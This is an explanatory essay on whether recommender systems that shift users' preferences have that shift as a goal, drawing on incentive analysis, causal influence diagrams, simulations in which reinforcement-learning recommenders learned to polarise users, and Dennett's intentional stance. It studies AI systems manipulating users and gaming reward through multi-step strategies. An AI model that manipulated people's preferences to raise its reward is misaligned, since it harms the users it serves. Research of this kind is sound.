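# Whether a recommender that shifts its users' preferences has the goal of shifting them

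## Recommenders that change what their users want, and the question of whose goal that is

A recommender selects or ranks items for a user, such as the next video on YouTube or the posts at the top of a feed on X. Most recommenders predict how the user will react to each available item and put the items with the best predicted reactions first. Billions of people use such services, and what they see can change what they want. When a user's tastes change after months of recommendations, observers may agree on everything that happened but disagree about whether anyone or anything had the change as a goal. One might say that the algorithm set out to change the user, another that the change was a side effect, and a third might point to the company that profits from it.

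### How a recommender works

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) splits recommendation into four stages. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A quick search then narrows the remaining items, which can number in the billions, to a set of candidates. A more detailed model scores each candidate for this user in this context. A last pass reorders the list for other reasons, such as to keep one author from filling the screen.

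X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, so outsiders can follow the steps there in some detail. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced what happens when a user opens the "For You" timeline. The service gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Filters drop posts that are more than 48 hours old or that the user has already seen. A model then predicts fifteen probabilities for each post: that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The post's score is a weighted sum of these predictions:

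score = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(reply) + w₃ · P(repost) + …

After some adjustments to the scores, the highest-scoring posts go to the top. For instance, a reply from an account the user does not follow keeps 56% of its score under the code's default settings.

The weights affect the ranking as much as the predictions do. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, quotes a simplified formula in which a like counts 1, a comment 3 and a share 10. Suppose the predicted probabilities that a user will like, comment on and share a post are 0.30, 0.02 and 0.01 for post A, and 0.10, 0.10 and 0.03 for post B. On these three terms, B ranks first, with 0.70 to A's 0.46. If all three weights are 1, A ranks first, with 0.33 to B's 0.23, though the predictions are unchanged. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X, likewise treats the predictions as forecasts and the weights as the platform's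 judgment of what each reaction is worth. Bekavac and Mayer found thirty such weights in X's 2025 code, all with a default of zero because X sets the working values elsewhere. In the weights X did publish, in August 2026, a reply counts 5.0, down from 13.5.

The predictions come from records of behaviour. Narayanan (2023), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, summarises the method as asking how similar users reacted to similar posts. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos.

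The *deployed model* is the trained model that serves users between one training run and the next. Its parameters stay fixed, so it computes scores but doesn't learn from the clicks that follow. Learning happens in the *retraining loop*, the repeated cycle in which a model serves users, the service logs their reactions, and the next model trains on the log. In industrial systems, according to *DIET* (2026), the new model usually inherits the old one's parameters. The cycle can be fast. Yandex Music, a streaming service, delivers new parameters to its recommender every ten minutes, and the *Sona Technical Report* (2026) reports a median delay of 45 minutes between a listener's action and an updated model.

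Engineers train a supervised recommender to predict the user's immediate reaction, and a reinforcement-learning recommender to choose items that yield a high total reward over many future steps. Whether shifting users' preferences helps a model meet its training objective depends heavily on which kind of recommender it is.

### What counts as a preference shift

A *preference shift* is a change in what a user wants or values that would not have occurred without the recommendations shown. The definition excludes other changes because tastes also change on their own. A teenager who stops watching cartoons, for example, has probably just grown older. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) therefore compare a user's preferences under a given recommender with "natural" shifts, which they approximate as the changes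 that would occur in the same user if a recommender picked items at random. This baseline is rough because random items also influence people, but some comparison of this kind is unavoidable.

In a log of clicks, a user learning something new can look just like a change in preferences. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (Zach Freitas-Groff, 2021) describes a user who discovers a YouTube channel and then reliably clicks its videos. Perhaps this user always liked woodworking and has only now learned where to find it. The user's clicks would then change and become easier to predict without any change in preferences.

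An outside observer can't easily tell whether a recommender has changed its users' preferences or found ones they already had. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a short-video platform that, between one and five in the morning, boosted clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed. Late-night use among the users in the campaign rose by 14.75%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing too little celebrity content to people who would have enjoyed it, and that once their responses to the reminders were logged, the next version of the recommender showed them more. If so, the recommender discovered an existing taste rather than creating one. The researchers support this by looking at which kinds of content gained and which users responded.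 A platform that looked only at total usage would see the same rise if the campaign had made people fonder of celebrities.

The mix of users can also change. Suppose 60 of 100 users like one narrow kind of video and the other 40 have broad tastes. If 20 of the 40 come to like only the narrow kind, 80% of the audience has narrow tastes. If 25 of the 40 get bored and leave instead, 60 of the remaining 75 users have narrow tastes, which is also 80%, even though nobody's tastes have changed.

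Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use a term that covers both cases. An *auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a learning system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. If x is the user who turns up and y is what that user clicks, a change in the user base changes P(x), which statisticians call covariate shift. A change in the users themselves, so that the same user clicks on different things, changes P(y | x), which is called concept shift. Neither shift is bad in itself. In one of the paper's examples, a collision alarm that works changes its own data by preventing the crashes it predicts. Concept shift can also happen without a change in preferences, as when the woodworker with the new channel clicks differently.

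"Wanting" is also ambiguous. Brown, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting to watch one more video, from second-order desires, such as wanting to be a person who can put the phone down. Clicks mostly record first-order desires. A recommender could strengthen someone's desire for short videos without changing their low opinion of that desire.

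### Russell's claim and a doubt about it

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known statement of the worry in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell discusses algorithms that select social media content to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item shown. According to Russell, the way to get the most clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like. A more predictable user is easier to supply with items that get clicks, and Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. So the algorithm learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind, to maximise its reward, "like any rational entity". Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. The argument does not require clever algorithms, and Russell remarks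 that these ones "aren't particularly intelligent" (Murray quotes the passage at greater length in *Algorithms That Change Us*).

To say that a recommender aims to shift its users' preferences is to make four claims: users' tastes have moved, recommendations moved them, the movement raised the algorithm's reward, and the algorithm learned to produce the movement because it raised the reward. The fourth claim makes the shift sound like a goal, and it could be false even if the other three are true.

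Freitas-Groff accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubts that the systems of 2021 did. Freitas-Groff argues that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from it would be lost in the noise and negligible compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. There is some support for the point about noise: Narayanan reports that on most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. But Narayanan also notes that recommenders which are poor at predicting individuals can be accurate in the aggregate, and an effect too small to notice in one person may well show up across millions. The comparison with present tastes is harder to answer, but it probably weakens with time, because the better a recommender serves those tastes, the less it can gain by serving them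 better still.

Freitas-Groff ended by asking for evidence. A year later Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, were much more cautious than Russell's book, writing that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable and manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

### Whose goal, and what kind of relation

Even if everyone agreed that a recommender had shifted its users' preferences, it would still be unclear what "the algorithm" refers to in a sentence such as Russell's. It could be the deployed model, a fixed function that turns a user's history into scores. It could be the training process, which made the current model and will make the next one. That process includes the log, the rule that grades predictions, the updates, and any comparison that decides which of several rival models survives. Or the word could refer loosely to the company, which decides what the model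 predicts and how much each predicted reaction is worth. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) argues that platforms rank by engagement because doing so keeps users coming back, so clicks are not the company's final goal.

Perhaps none of them has the goal of shifting users' preferences. Narayanan objects to explanations of social media that blame only the algorithm or only its users, because many effects emerge from the two together, and the people who make content then adapt to those effects.

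Whoever the candidate is, the shift can relate to their goals in four ways. It may be the end itself. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), for example, mentions work that used a recommender to make people less polarised. The shift may instead be a means, as in Russell's picture, where predictable users are worth having only because they click. It may also be a foreseen side effect, as when a product team expects a new feed to narrow people's tastes but launches it for unrelated reasons, and would do so even if tastes stayed the same. Finally, it may be an effect no one foresaw, as when the sleep reminders kept people up.

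Writers on the subject tend to blur whose goal it is to change users' preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) says that intelligent systems can alter what people want "intentionally or as a byproduct of optimization", but doesn't settle whose intention that would be. Carroll and colleagues write that recommenders trained for long-term engagement will have "incentives to manipulate users as a side-effect". The two halves of that phrase are consistent if they apply to different parties: the manipulation is a side effect of what the designers chose, and a means to a high score for the model they trained. Franklin (2022) observes that preference changes are often unintended yet benefit the system's owners by making users more predictable. That benefit is weak evidence that the owners aimed for the changes. Franklin also asks whether an AI system would have an incentive to intend such changes,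 which is a question about the system's goals rather than the owners'.

The answers lead to different predictions. If a model has the goal of narrowing its users' preferences, then after one narrow series is removed, it should recommend another item with the same effect, even one that gets fewer clicks today. If the narrowing is a by-product of recommending a popular series, it should stop when that series is removed.

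How to repair the system depends on whether the trouble lies in the retraining loop or in the deployed model's weights. If it lies in the loop, replacing the model helps little, because the loop will soon produce another like it. Changing the loop is also risky. In simulations by Krueger and colleagues, adding a procedure that compares several learners and copies the better ones could completely change what the learners did, even though the performance measure stayed the same. If the trouble lies in the weights, the company can alter them and leave the predictions as they are. *Constructive Alignment* proposes limits on how far a system may move a person's preferences, both in total and at each step. These limits apply whatever the reason for the movement, but they require somebody to measure it.

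Whose goal the shift is also affects who is to blame. Most people would judge a company that set out to change its users more harshly than one that failed to notice it was doing so, and it is odd to blame a fixed function. Carroll and colleagues hold that whoever chooses a recommender also implicitly chooses how to influence its users. If they are right, the company bears some responsibility even if it didn't aim to change them.

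### An example with two tastes

A small invented example makes it possible to compare the proposed answers on the same numbers. Each day, a recommender shows a user either a varied feed of clips on many subjects or a narrow series of episodes on one subject. The user either clicks or doesn't. The user's taste is either broad or narrow, and the recommender can determine which from the log.

| | Varied feed | Narrow series |
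|---|---|---|
| Probability that a broad-taste user clicks, first version | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Probability that a broad-taste user clicks, second version | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Probability that a narrow-taste user clicks, both versions | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Probability that a day of this option turns a broad taste narrow, both versions | 0 | 0.2 |

The versions differ in one number. In the first, a broad-taste user is somewhat less likely to click the narrow series than the varied feed, and in the second somewhat more likely. The change of taste is permanent and takes effect the next day, whether or not the user clicked.

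This is a preference shift by construction, because the user learns nothing about what is on offer, nobody joins or leaves the service, and a broad taste would stay broad without the narrow series. The figures keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates. Real tastes change gradually and sometimes change back, and no platform has a click rate near 0.9.

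## Incentive: when a supervised or a reinforcement-learning recommender gains by shifting preferences

In the example with two tastes, a user with a narrow taste clicks on nine days out of ten, and a user with a broad taste clicks on five or six. A recommender scored on clicks can therefore score higher if its users' tastes narrow. It has an *incentive* to narrow them, which means only that doing so would improve the score engineers train it on, whether or not it ever learns to do so.

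Researchers like incentives because they can use them to predict a system's behaviour without examining its internals. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess player, human or program, who often has an incentive to capture the opponent's queen. *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) also recommends incentives as a guide to behaviour when a system's workings are not fully understood. But predicting that the player will try to capture the queen assumes that it is good enough to do what helps it win. A recommender may not be good enough to shift preferences when it would gain by doing so, or its training may not register the gain.

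### From a present incentive to a pursued one

Krueger and colleagues distinguish whether an incentive exists from whether a learner acts on it. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*, and the learner behaves as if the incentive did not exist. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it performs the behaviour. In their example, a recommender could raise its accuracy by driving away the users who are hardest to predict. This incentive is present whenever some kinds of user are easier to predict than others. It may stay hidden if training does not take into account how recommendations affect which users come back. Even if the incentive is revealed, the recommender may not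 pursue it, because working out which items drive people away may be too hard or because another behaviour raises the score more.

The two-taste example shows how a supervised recommender, which engineers train to predict clicks accurately rather than to collect them, can have a hidden incentive to shift preferences. Suppose they score each prediction by its squared error, counting a click as 1 and no click as 0. Even a perfect predictor has an expected error of p(1 − p), where p is the true probability of a click. This error is 0.25 a day for a broad-taste user with the varied feed and 0.09 for a narrow-taste user with the series. Narrow-taste users are therefore easier to predict, much as Russell said of people with extreme views.

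In the first version, the recommender could narrow the user's taste by making a false prediction. If it put a broad-taste user's probability of clicking the series at 0.55 instead of the true 0.4, the series would go to the top of the list. The expected error would rise slightly at first, from 0.25 to 0.2625 a day, and then fall as the user's taste narrowed. Over ten days it would total about 1.67, against 2.50 for a recommender that predicted accurately and showed the varied feed. Ordinary training will not teach the recommender to do this, because no step credits a false prediction with the smaller errors that follow on later days. Training on each logged day moves the prediction towards what the user did that day. Broad-taste users click the series at a rate of 0.4, so training lowers the 0.55 until the varied feed is back on top.

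Krueger and colleagues built a bare version of this situation as a test. A learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the most accurate predictions are zero and zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number loses its randomness at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. Learners that used plain gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters bit by bit to reduce the error, passed the test by staying near zero. (Many failed once the researchers added population-based training, the copying procedure mentioned earlier.)

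A second test by Krueger and colleagues suggests that a myopic reinforcement learner, whose training counts only the reward of the current step, may still favor actions that raise later rewards. In the test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Whatever it did last time, defecting instead of cooperating adds half a point to its current reward but takes a full point off its next one. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A myopic agent should defect. Yet in three of five runs with Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

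This happened because the agent mostly repeated its last move, so its evidence about each action came mainly from rounds that followed the same action. It therefore credited the current move with the benefit of the previous one, which made cooperating and defecting look about equally good. The recommender in the two-taste example avoids this error as long as it receives the user's taste as an input, which the following calculations assume.

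### Reading incentives off a causal diagram

In a toy example, we can calculate whether an incentive is present. Nobody has the numbers to do this for a real service, but it may still be possible to tell which influences the recommender could gain from. A *causal influence diagram* represents a decision problem for this purpose. It has one kind of node for decisions, one for utilities (whatever the decision-maker is to maximise) and one for everything else. Arrows stand for direct causal influence, except that an arrow into a decision marks information available when the decision-maker chooses. The arrows never form a loop.

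Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw such a diagram for a recommender in *Agent Incentives*. The decision is which posts to show, and the utility is clicks. The recommender has a model of the user's original opinions. The posts may change those opinions, and the diagram labels the result "influenced user opinions". Both the posts and the influenced opinions affect the clicks.

A decision-maker can use a variable only if controlling it would be both useful and possible. A chess program would gain a great deal if its opponent resigned on the spot, but, as Carey and colleagues note, it may have no move that brings this about. Everitt and colleagues combine the two conditions in what they call an *instrumental control incentive*. Let U be the utility under an optimal policy. Now imagine that one variable, X, takes the value it would have had under a different decision d, while the actual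 decision keeps all its other effects. Write the utility in this imagined case as U with the subscript X_d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U_{X_d} | what the decision-maker observes] ≠ E[U | what the decision-maker observes]

for some alternative decision d. In other words, if the decision-maker could choose its effect on X separately from all its other effects, the choice would make a difference to its expected utility.

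A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. The user's original opinions fail this test because no choice of posts can change what someone thought beforehand. The influenced opinions pass because posts affect them and they in turn affect clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so posts that stir up strong emotions could raise the click rate. They also show that the path disappears if designers instead reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions.

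Here, "admits" means only that the incentive exists for at least one way of filling in the numbers behind the arrows. A missing path therefore rules the incentive out, while a path shows only that it is possible, and the diagram doesn't show how strong it would be. The definition also deliberately excludes side effects. If every optimal choice of posts kept users awake, but their tiredness didn't affect clicks, the recommender would have no instrumental control incentive on their sleep.

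Whether the path exists depends on the period over which the utility counts clicks. If the utility is today's click, there is no path through tomorrow's taste, because tomorrow's taste can't affect today's click. If the utility is the total over ten days, the path exists, because today's recommendation affects tomorrow's taste, which affects tomorrow's click. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove a general theorem of this kind in *MONA*. The MONA training method optimises one step at a time, for the immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will prove later. An agent trained this way has a control incentive on only the current state and reward, whereas an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent also has one on all later states and rewards.

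Krueger and colleagues hold that the incentive to shift users can be present but hidden under myopic training. This does not contradict Farquhar and colleagues, because Krueger and colleagues ask whether the shift would raise performance over time, while Farquhar and colleagues ask whether it would raise the one-step quantity that training maximises. In the first version of the two-taste example, a myopic recommender has an incentive to narrow its users' tastes under the first test but not the second.

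A one-step method can also favour shifting preferences if the score it maximises includes later effects on the user. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a recommender that supplements the usual prediction of immediate engagement with a forecast of how strong a listening habit the user will form with the item. The paper presents this as a way to serve long-term satisfaction, and it may well be one. But when a recommender ranks items by such a forecast, the score for each single-step choice already includes the benefits of changing the user. In the two-taste example, a recommender that ranked items by an accurate forecast of ten-day clicks would put the series first whenever showing it increased those clicks. Farquhar and colleagues similarly found that multi-step strategies for gaming the reward could return despite one-step training when the overseer's approval depended on the actual outcomes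 of actions.

### The two tastes over ten days

Suppose the user starts with a broad taste and the service counts clicks over ten days. In the first version, the myopic model shows the varied feed, which has 0.5 expected clicks that day, rather than the series, which has 0.4. It makes the same choice every day, so the user's taste stays broad and the expected total is 5.0 clicks.

Now suppose a long-horizon model shows the series every day. On day t the user still has a broad taste with probability 0.8^(t−1), so the expected number of clicks that day is

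0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8^(t−1).

This gives 0.4 on the first day, a sacrifice of 0.1 compared with the varied feed, then 0.5 on the second day and 0.58 on the third. After four days the series is ahead, with 2.12 clicks to 2.00, and after ten days it has earned about 6.77. (The very best plan earns 6.79. It returns to the varied feed for the last two days if the user's taste is still broad, because by then too little time remains to recover the 0.1.)

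In the second version, both models show the series. The myopic model does so because a broad-taste user is more likely to click it today, with a probability of 0.6 against 0.5.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic model shows a broad-taste user | Varied feed | Narrow series |
| Its expected clicks over ten days | 5.0 | 7.66 |
| Chance that it has narrowed the user's taste by the end | 0% | 89% |
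| Long-horizon model shows a broad-taste user | Narrow series | Narrow series |
| Its expected clicks over ten days | 6.77 | 7.66 |
| Chance that it has narrowed the user's taste by the end | 89% | 89% |

The definition of an instrumental control incentive lets us measure how much the model gains from changing the user's taste. In the first version, the long-horizon model chooses the series on the first day, and its expected total is 6.79 clicks if it follows the best plan afterwards. If the user's taste on the second day were instead broad, as it would have been after the varied feed, and everything else stayed the same, the expected total would be 6.36. The model therefore gains 0.43 expected clicks solely through the change in the user's taste, well above the 0.1 it gave up by choosing the series.

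In the second version, the same calculation gives 0.26 clicks, so the long-horizon model has a control incentive there as well. The myopic model has none in either version. In the second version it shows the series only because users click it today, but an observer would record the same recommendations, clicks and narrowed users for both models.

The incentive in the first version is also fairly fragile, and has vanished by the time two days remain. If the service runs indefinitely but discounts the future, so that each click counts for γ times as much as a click one day earlier, the recommender gains by shifting the user only when γ is above about 0.56. Designers of long-horizon recommenders usually meet this condition, since they set γ close to 1.

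How users behave once their tastes have narrowed matters more. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their tastes. In an earlier model of the same kind, *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user who gradually clicks less drifts back to their original opinion but gives up the platform. If narrow-taste users in the first version of the two-taste example grew wary and clicked the series with probability 0.55 instead of 0.9, no plan that included the series would beat ten days of the varied feed, and the recommender would no longer gain by narrowing tastes. Users can thus remove the incentive without any change to the algorithm, if they notice that their tastes are being shifted.

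### A simulated recommender that polarised its users

The calculations above find the best plan by working backwards from known probabilities. A real recommender has to learn from clicks, with no built-in information that tastes can change. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) tested whether a standard algorithm would find such a plan.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's causal diagram includes users' opinions, which the recommender never records. Suppose two students, Alice and Bob, have both clicked the same three articles about student politics, Alice out of interest and Bob because some friends were in the photos. The recommender's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click an article on federal politics next. This hidden difference affects later clicks, and recommendations can change it, so the diagram has a path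 from the recommendation through the user's hidden opinions to the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it *user tampering* when a recommender makes use of that path. Tampering is learnable if changing the hidden opinions would raise the expected reward. A recommender exploits it if its policy differs anywhere from the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. By this standard, the long-horizon model in the two-taste example exploits tampering in the first version but not in the second, where it would show the series even if doing so had no effect on later preferences.

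The simulation had a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. A strong-left user clicked left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.1. A moderate-left user had probabilities of 0.3 for the left, 0.25 for the centre and 0.1 for the right. Two right-wing users mirrored these, and a centrist clicked centrist articles with probability 0.4 and the rest with 0.2. In each episode, the recommender made 30 recommendations to one of the five users and earned one point per click. Its input was the number of articles it had shown from each source and the number of those the user had clicked.

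Kasirzadeh and Evans then made it possible for the simulated users to become polarised, inspired by studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media hardened people's own. Each time the recommender showed a left-wing user a right-wing article, that user's probability of clicking left-wing articles was multiplied by a random factor that averaged more than one, up to a ceiling of 0.75. Right-wing users reacted to left-wing articles in the same way, and the centrist's click probabilities never changed. They trained the recommender with the simple table-based form of Q-learning, with γ set to 0.999. They chose this over the neural-network form used in industry because it provably converges towards the best policy, so a weak algorithm could not explain a harmless result.

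They ran the finished policy for 10,000 episodes with each user. With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of an episode on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, and the users, now more left-wing than before, clicked on them. It treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right swapped. It showed the centrist user articles that suited that user. The same three phases appeared with users who were not part of training, such as one who clicked left-wing articles with probability 0.5 and all others with probability 0.05.

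The second phase is hard to explain except by its effect on the user. Each right-wing article shown to a strong-left user reduces expected clicks by 0.3, three times the daily loss in the two-taste example, and the recommender can already estimate the user's leaning fairly well. The centrist user serves as a control, since polarisation was not possible there and the phase did not occur.

A crude rule that recommended at random for the first ten steps, then always chose the source with the best click rate so far, earned about as much as the trained policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because retraining repeatedly led to the polarising policy, although other policies would have done about as well. But ten random recommendations include about three from the opposing side, so the crude rule also polarised its users a little, by accident. The comparison therefore does not show how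 much a recommender could have earned from users it had not polarised at all.

### Myopic and long-horizon training compared

Carroll and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in 2022. In their simulation, a preference is a direction on a circle, and all users start near 130 degrees. Users choose less erratically around 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender can get more engagement from users with those preferences. At each step, users lean towards preferences that would make them engage more with the items they expect to see, but they remain partly attached to their current preferences. The researchers trained both recommenders with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, one on immediate engagement and the other on total engagement over time.

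They then valued each item a user chose in three ways: by the user's preferences at the time, by the user's initial preferences, and by the "natural" preferences that random recommendations would have produced. They trained a third recommender on all three values at once, which in effect penalized it for shifting users' preferences.

| | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
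| Engagement by preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Engagement by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Engagement by natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender did 35% worse than the myopic one on the sum, the metric Carroll and colleagues prefer, and the myopic one did 40% worse than the one with the penalty. (The sums differ slightly from the column totals because of rounding.) The separate rows are more informative. The long-horizon recommender had the most engaged users of the three, but the items they were choosing had become worthless to them by the preferences they had started with.

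The penalised recommender's lead means little by itself, because the researchers graded it on the quantity they had trained it to maximise. Engagement also fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call slight but few companies would. The comparison between the first two columns is fairer, since neither recommender was trained on the measures in the lower rows. Long-horizon training moved users further than myopic training did and gave them less of what they had originally wanted. But the myopic recommender also moved its users towards the same region of the circle, though less strongly. Similarly, the myopic model in the second version of the two-taste example narrows its user's tastes without any control incentive.

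Both teams designed their simulated users so that their preferences could shift. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising rule themselves, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive. The experiments therefore show that ordinary algorithms can find a way to gain by shifting users' preferences when one exists, without being instructed to look for it. They provide no evidence about how often a recommender could gain by shifting real users' preferences, or how much.

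### Simulations since 2024

Most work since then has studied either the gains from planning ahead or the drift in users' opinions, but not both together.

*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) replaces hand-written simulated users with a learned simulator. When the researchers changed a simulated user's past ratings for a favourite category from five stars to one, the simulator's response to the next item in that category changed. They also let several recommenders interact with the simulator for ten turns and compared the total rewards. The learned simulator makes the users more lifelike but the question of incentives harder to settle. If responses depend on history, earlier items may have changed the user's taste or merely given the simulator more information about it, and the total reward doesn't distinguish the two.

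A recommender can also gain by planning ahead when nobody's taste changes. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and two categories of content. The recommender can't tell the types apart, and a user leaves for good after the first item they dislike. The first type likes category one with probability 0.95 and category two with probability 0.79. The second type likes them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.81. A myopic recommender shows category two, which has the better average, and the expected number of liked items per user is 4.01. The best long-horizon policy shows category one, which raises the expected number to 9.55. Nearly all of these come from the first type, since most users of the second type leave after a single item. Measured only by total clicks, this is the same kind of gain as in the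 first version of the two-taste example, but it comes from a change in which users stay rather than in what they like.

Several models show that opinions can move a long way without any planning by the recommender. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), the recommender shows each user content that matches their current opinion, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Users who start slightly above the middle drift towards 1, and those who start slightly below it drift towards 0. In a simulation with 100 users and 30 steps, mixing in more diverse content reduced both polarisation and engagement. The recommender in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) does learn, but on the assumption that tastes are fixed, so its model of users cannot represent the changes it causes in them.

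Researchers have recently begun to simulate users with language models. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) does this to study how different recommendation mechanisms affect polarisation. Its simulated users have no memory of earlier posts, and each interaction has a single step, so a recommender could hardly change a user now to get more clicks later. The paper acknowledges that whether such users behave like people is an open question.

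Some researchers reward a recommender directly for shifting users' preferences, so its incentive to do so is clear. In *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (2024), a reinforcement learner receives more reward the closer users' opinions come to a target set by the researchers. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* also uses rewards designed to encourage manipulation. The incentive is harder to judge when the reward depends only on clicks.

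Like the penalty, the later limits on influence in *Constructive Alignment* rely on a comparison with a baseline policy, but the paper argues that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development. That is probably true, and it makes the limits harder to compute.

### What an incentive does not establish

A recommender with an incentive to shift preferences may still not shift them. The training method may not account for the gain, as in the supervised case, or the gain may be too small and noisy to learn from, as Freitas-Groff suspected of the systems of 2021. The model may also be too limited to represent the strategy, or the data may never contain the sequence of recommendations that would show the strategy to be worthwhile. Krueger and colleagues note that these explanations are hard to tell apart from the outside, which is why they used simple tests. If a large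 recommender doesn't shift its users' preferences, its training may not account for the incentive, or it may have failed so far to learn something that a larger model would learn.

A recommender can also shift its users' preferences without having an incentive to. Take the second version of the two-taste example and suppose that users with a narrow taste soon grow bored, so that they click the series with probability 0.3 instead of 0.9. Narrowing a user's taste now lowers the score, because ten days of the series yield about 4.34 clicks, against 5.0 for the varied feed. The myopic model still shows the series to a user with a broad taste, because the probability of a click today is 0.6 for the series and 0.5 for the varied feed. It therefore keeps narrowing its users' tastes even though it gets fewer clicks overall. Farquhar and colleagues make a related point that their method removes the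 incentive that reinforcement learning creates for multi-step strategies, but can't guarantee that a model won't follow one, because the model may have learned to do so in another part of its training.

A recommender with no incentive to shift preferences does not necessarily protect them. If training takes no account of users' future tastes, the model is indifferent to how those tastes change, and it will narrow them whenever the popular item happens to have that effect. Designers could instead create an incentive to preserve tastes, but Krueger and colleagues think indifference is often better, because people also change their preferences for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument. A recommender with a strong incentive to preserve tastes would withhold the narrow series even from someone who had thought it over and wanted to become an expert on its subject.

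## The intentional stance: whether a goal of shifting preferences helps to predict the model

An incentive depends on what would raise a recommender's training score, whereas a goal would be a property of the recommender itself. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed testing whether a system has a goal by treating it as if it did and seeing whether this helps to predict its behavior. This test doesn't require looking inside the system.

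### Dennett's three stances

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict the moves of a chess computer. In the *physical stance*, one calculates the machine's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would take far too much calculation for a whole game, so people mostly use it to predict breakdowns, such as that an unplugged computer won't answer. In the *design stance*, one assumes that every part will do its job and works through the program's instructions to find the next move. In the *intentional stance*, one expects the computer to make the best move for a player who wants to win and knows the position. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

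We can take any of the three stances toward a recommender. An engineer who expects a feed to fail because a data centre has lost power takes the physical stance. Someone who reads X's published code and adds up the weighted predictions takes the design stance. Russell took the intentional stance when he described an algorithm that modifies its users' minds as any rational entity would.

Dennett at first set aside whether the chess computer really has beliefs and desires. Ten years later, *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) answered the question. On this account, to have a belief or desire is to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts, and whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief or desire. To exclude trivial cases, Dennett adds that the stance must help us predict something we couldn't already predict without it. One could predict that a lectern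 will stay where it is because it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world, but everyone already knew it would stay put, and the desire was made up to fit.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data, including any exceptions, is shorter than an item-by-item list. Suppose a log contains 10,000 choices between the varied feed and the narrow series. Listing them one by one takes 10,000 bits. If the recommender chose the series nine times out of ten, the rule "show the series" plus an efficient list of the exceptions takes about 4,700 bits. The rule therefore describes a real pattern, even though it is wrong a tenth of the time.

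### The argument that the recommender has the goal

Applied to recommenders, Dennett's account yields an argument with three premises:

1. A system has a goal if the most predictive interpretation of it as a rational agent includes that goal, and this interpretation predicts things that we could not easily have predicted otherwise.
2. Treating the recommender as a rational agent predicts its recommendations in this way.
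3. The most predictive interpretation includes a goal of shifting users' preferences.

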